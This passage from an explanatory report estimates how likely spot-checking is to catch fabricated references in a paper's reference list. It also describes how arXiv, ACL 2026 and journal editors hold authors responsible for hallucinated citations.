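So the sample looks clean about 56% of the time. The table shows what happens with larger samples.

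| References opened | Chance of missing both | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 6% |
| 20 | 24% | 24% |
| 30 | 6% | 56% |
| 39 | 0% | 95% |
| 40 | 0% | 100% |

A researcher who finds one fake should open the rest of the references, so the middle column matters most for deciding whether to trust the list. But checking 30 references still leaves a 6% chance of missing both fakes, and removing both for certain means opening all 40, which takes two hours at three minutes each. Two fakes in 40 is realistic, since Zhao and colleagues found that papers with a small proportion of unmatched references accounted for most of the increase.

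An automatic checker wouldn't save much of this work. At the rates Badalova and Mayr measured, RefChecker would flag about 21 of the 40 references, and only two of those would be fabricated. The researcher would have to look up all the flagged references to find those two, and would still not know whether the remaining papers support the claims.

### Who is responsible for the errors

Under publication rules, authors are responsible for what they submit, whichever tool produced it. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv can suspend authors for a year if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked model output, such as a reference to a non-existent paper or a leftover instruction to fill in real results. arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. After the suspension, it may require some authors to submit only peer-reviewed work, typically until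 they have made three such submissions.

The ACL 2026 language-technology conference issued a statement on rejecting, without full review, papers that contain hallucinated references. According to Badalova and Mayr, the conference's final checks found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers it had already accepted. In a commentary on the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara wrote that authors must take responsibility for the entire manuscript, including the references.

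Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's policy but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. The rule also depends on easily verified evidence. A citation to a nonexistent paper meets that standard, but moderators will find it much harder to spot a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim.
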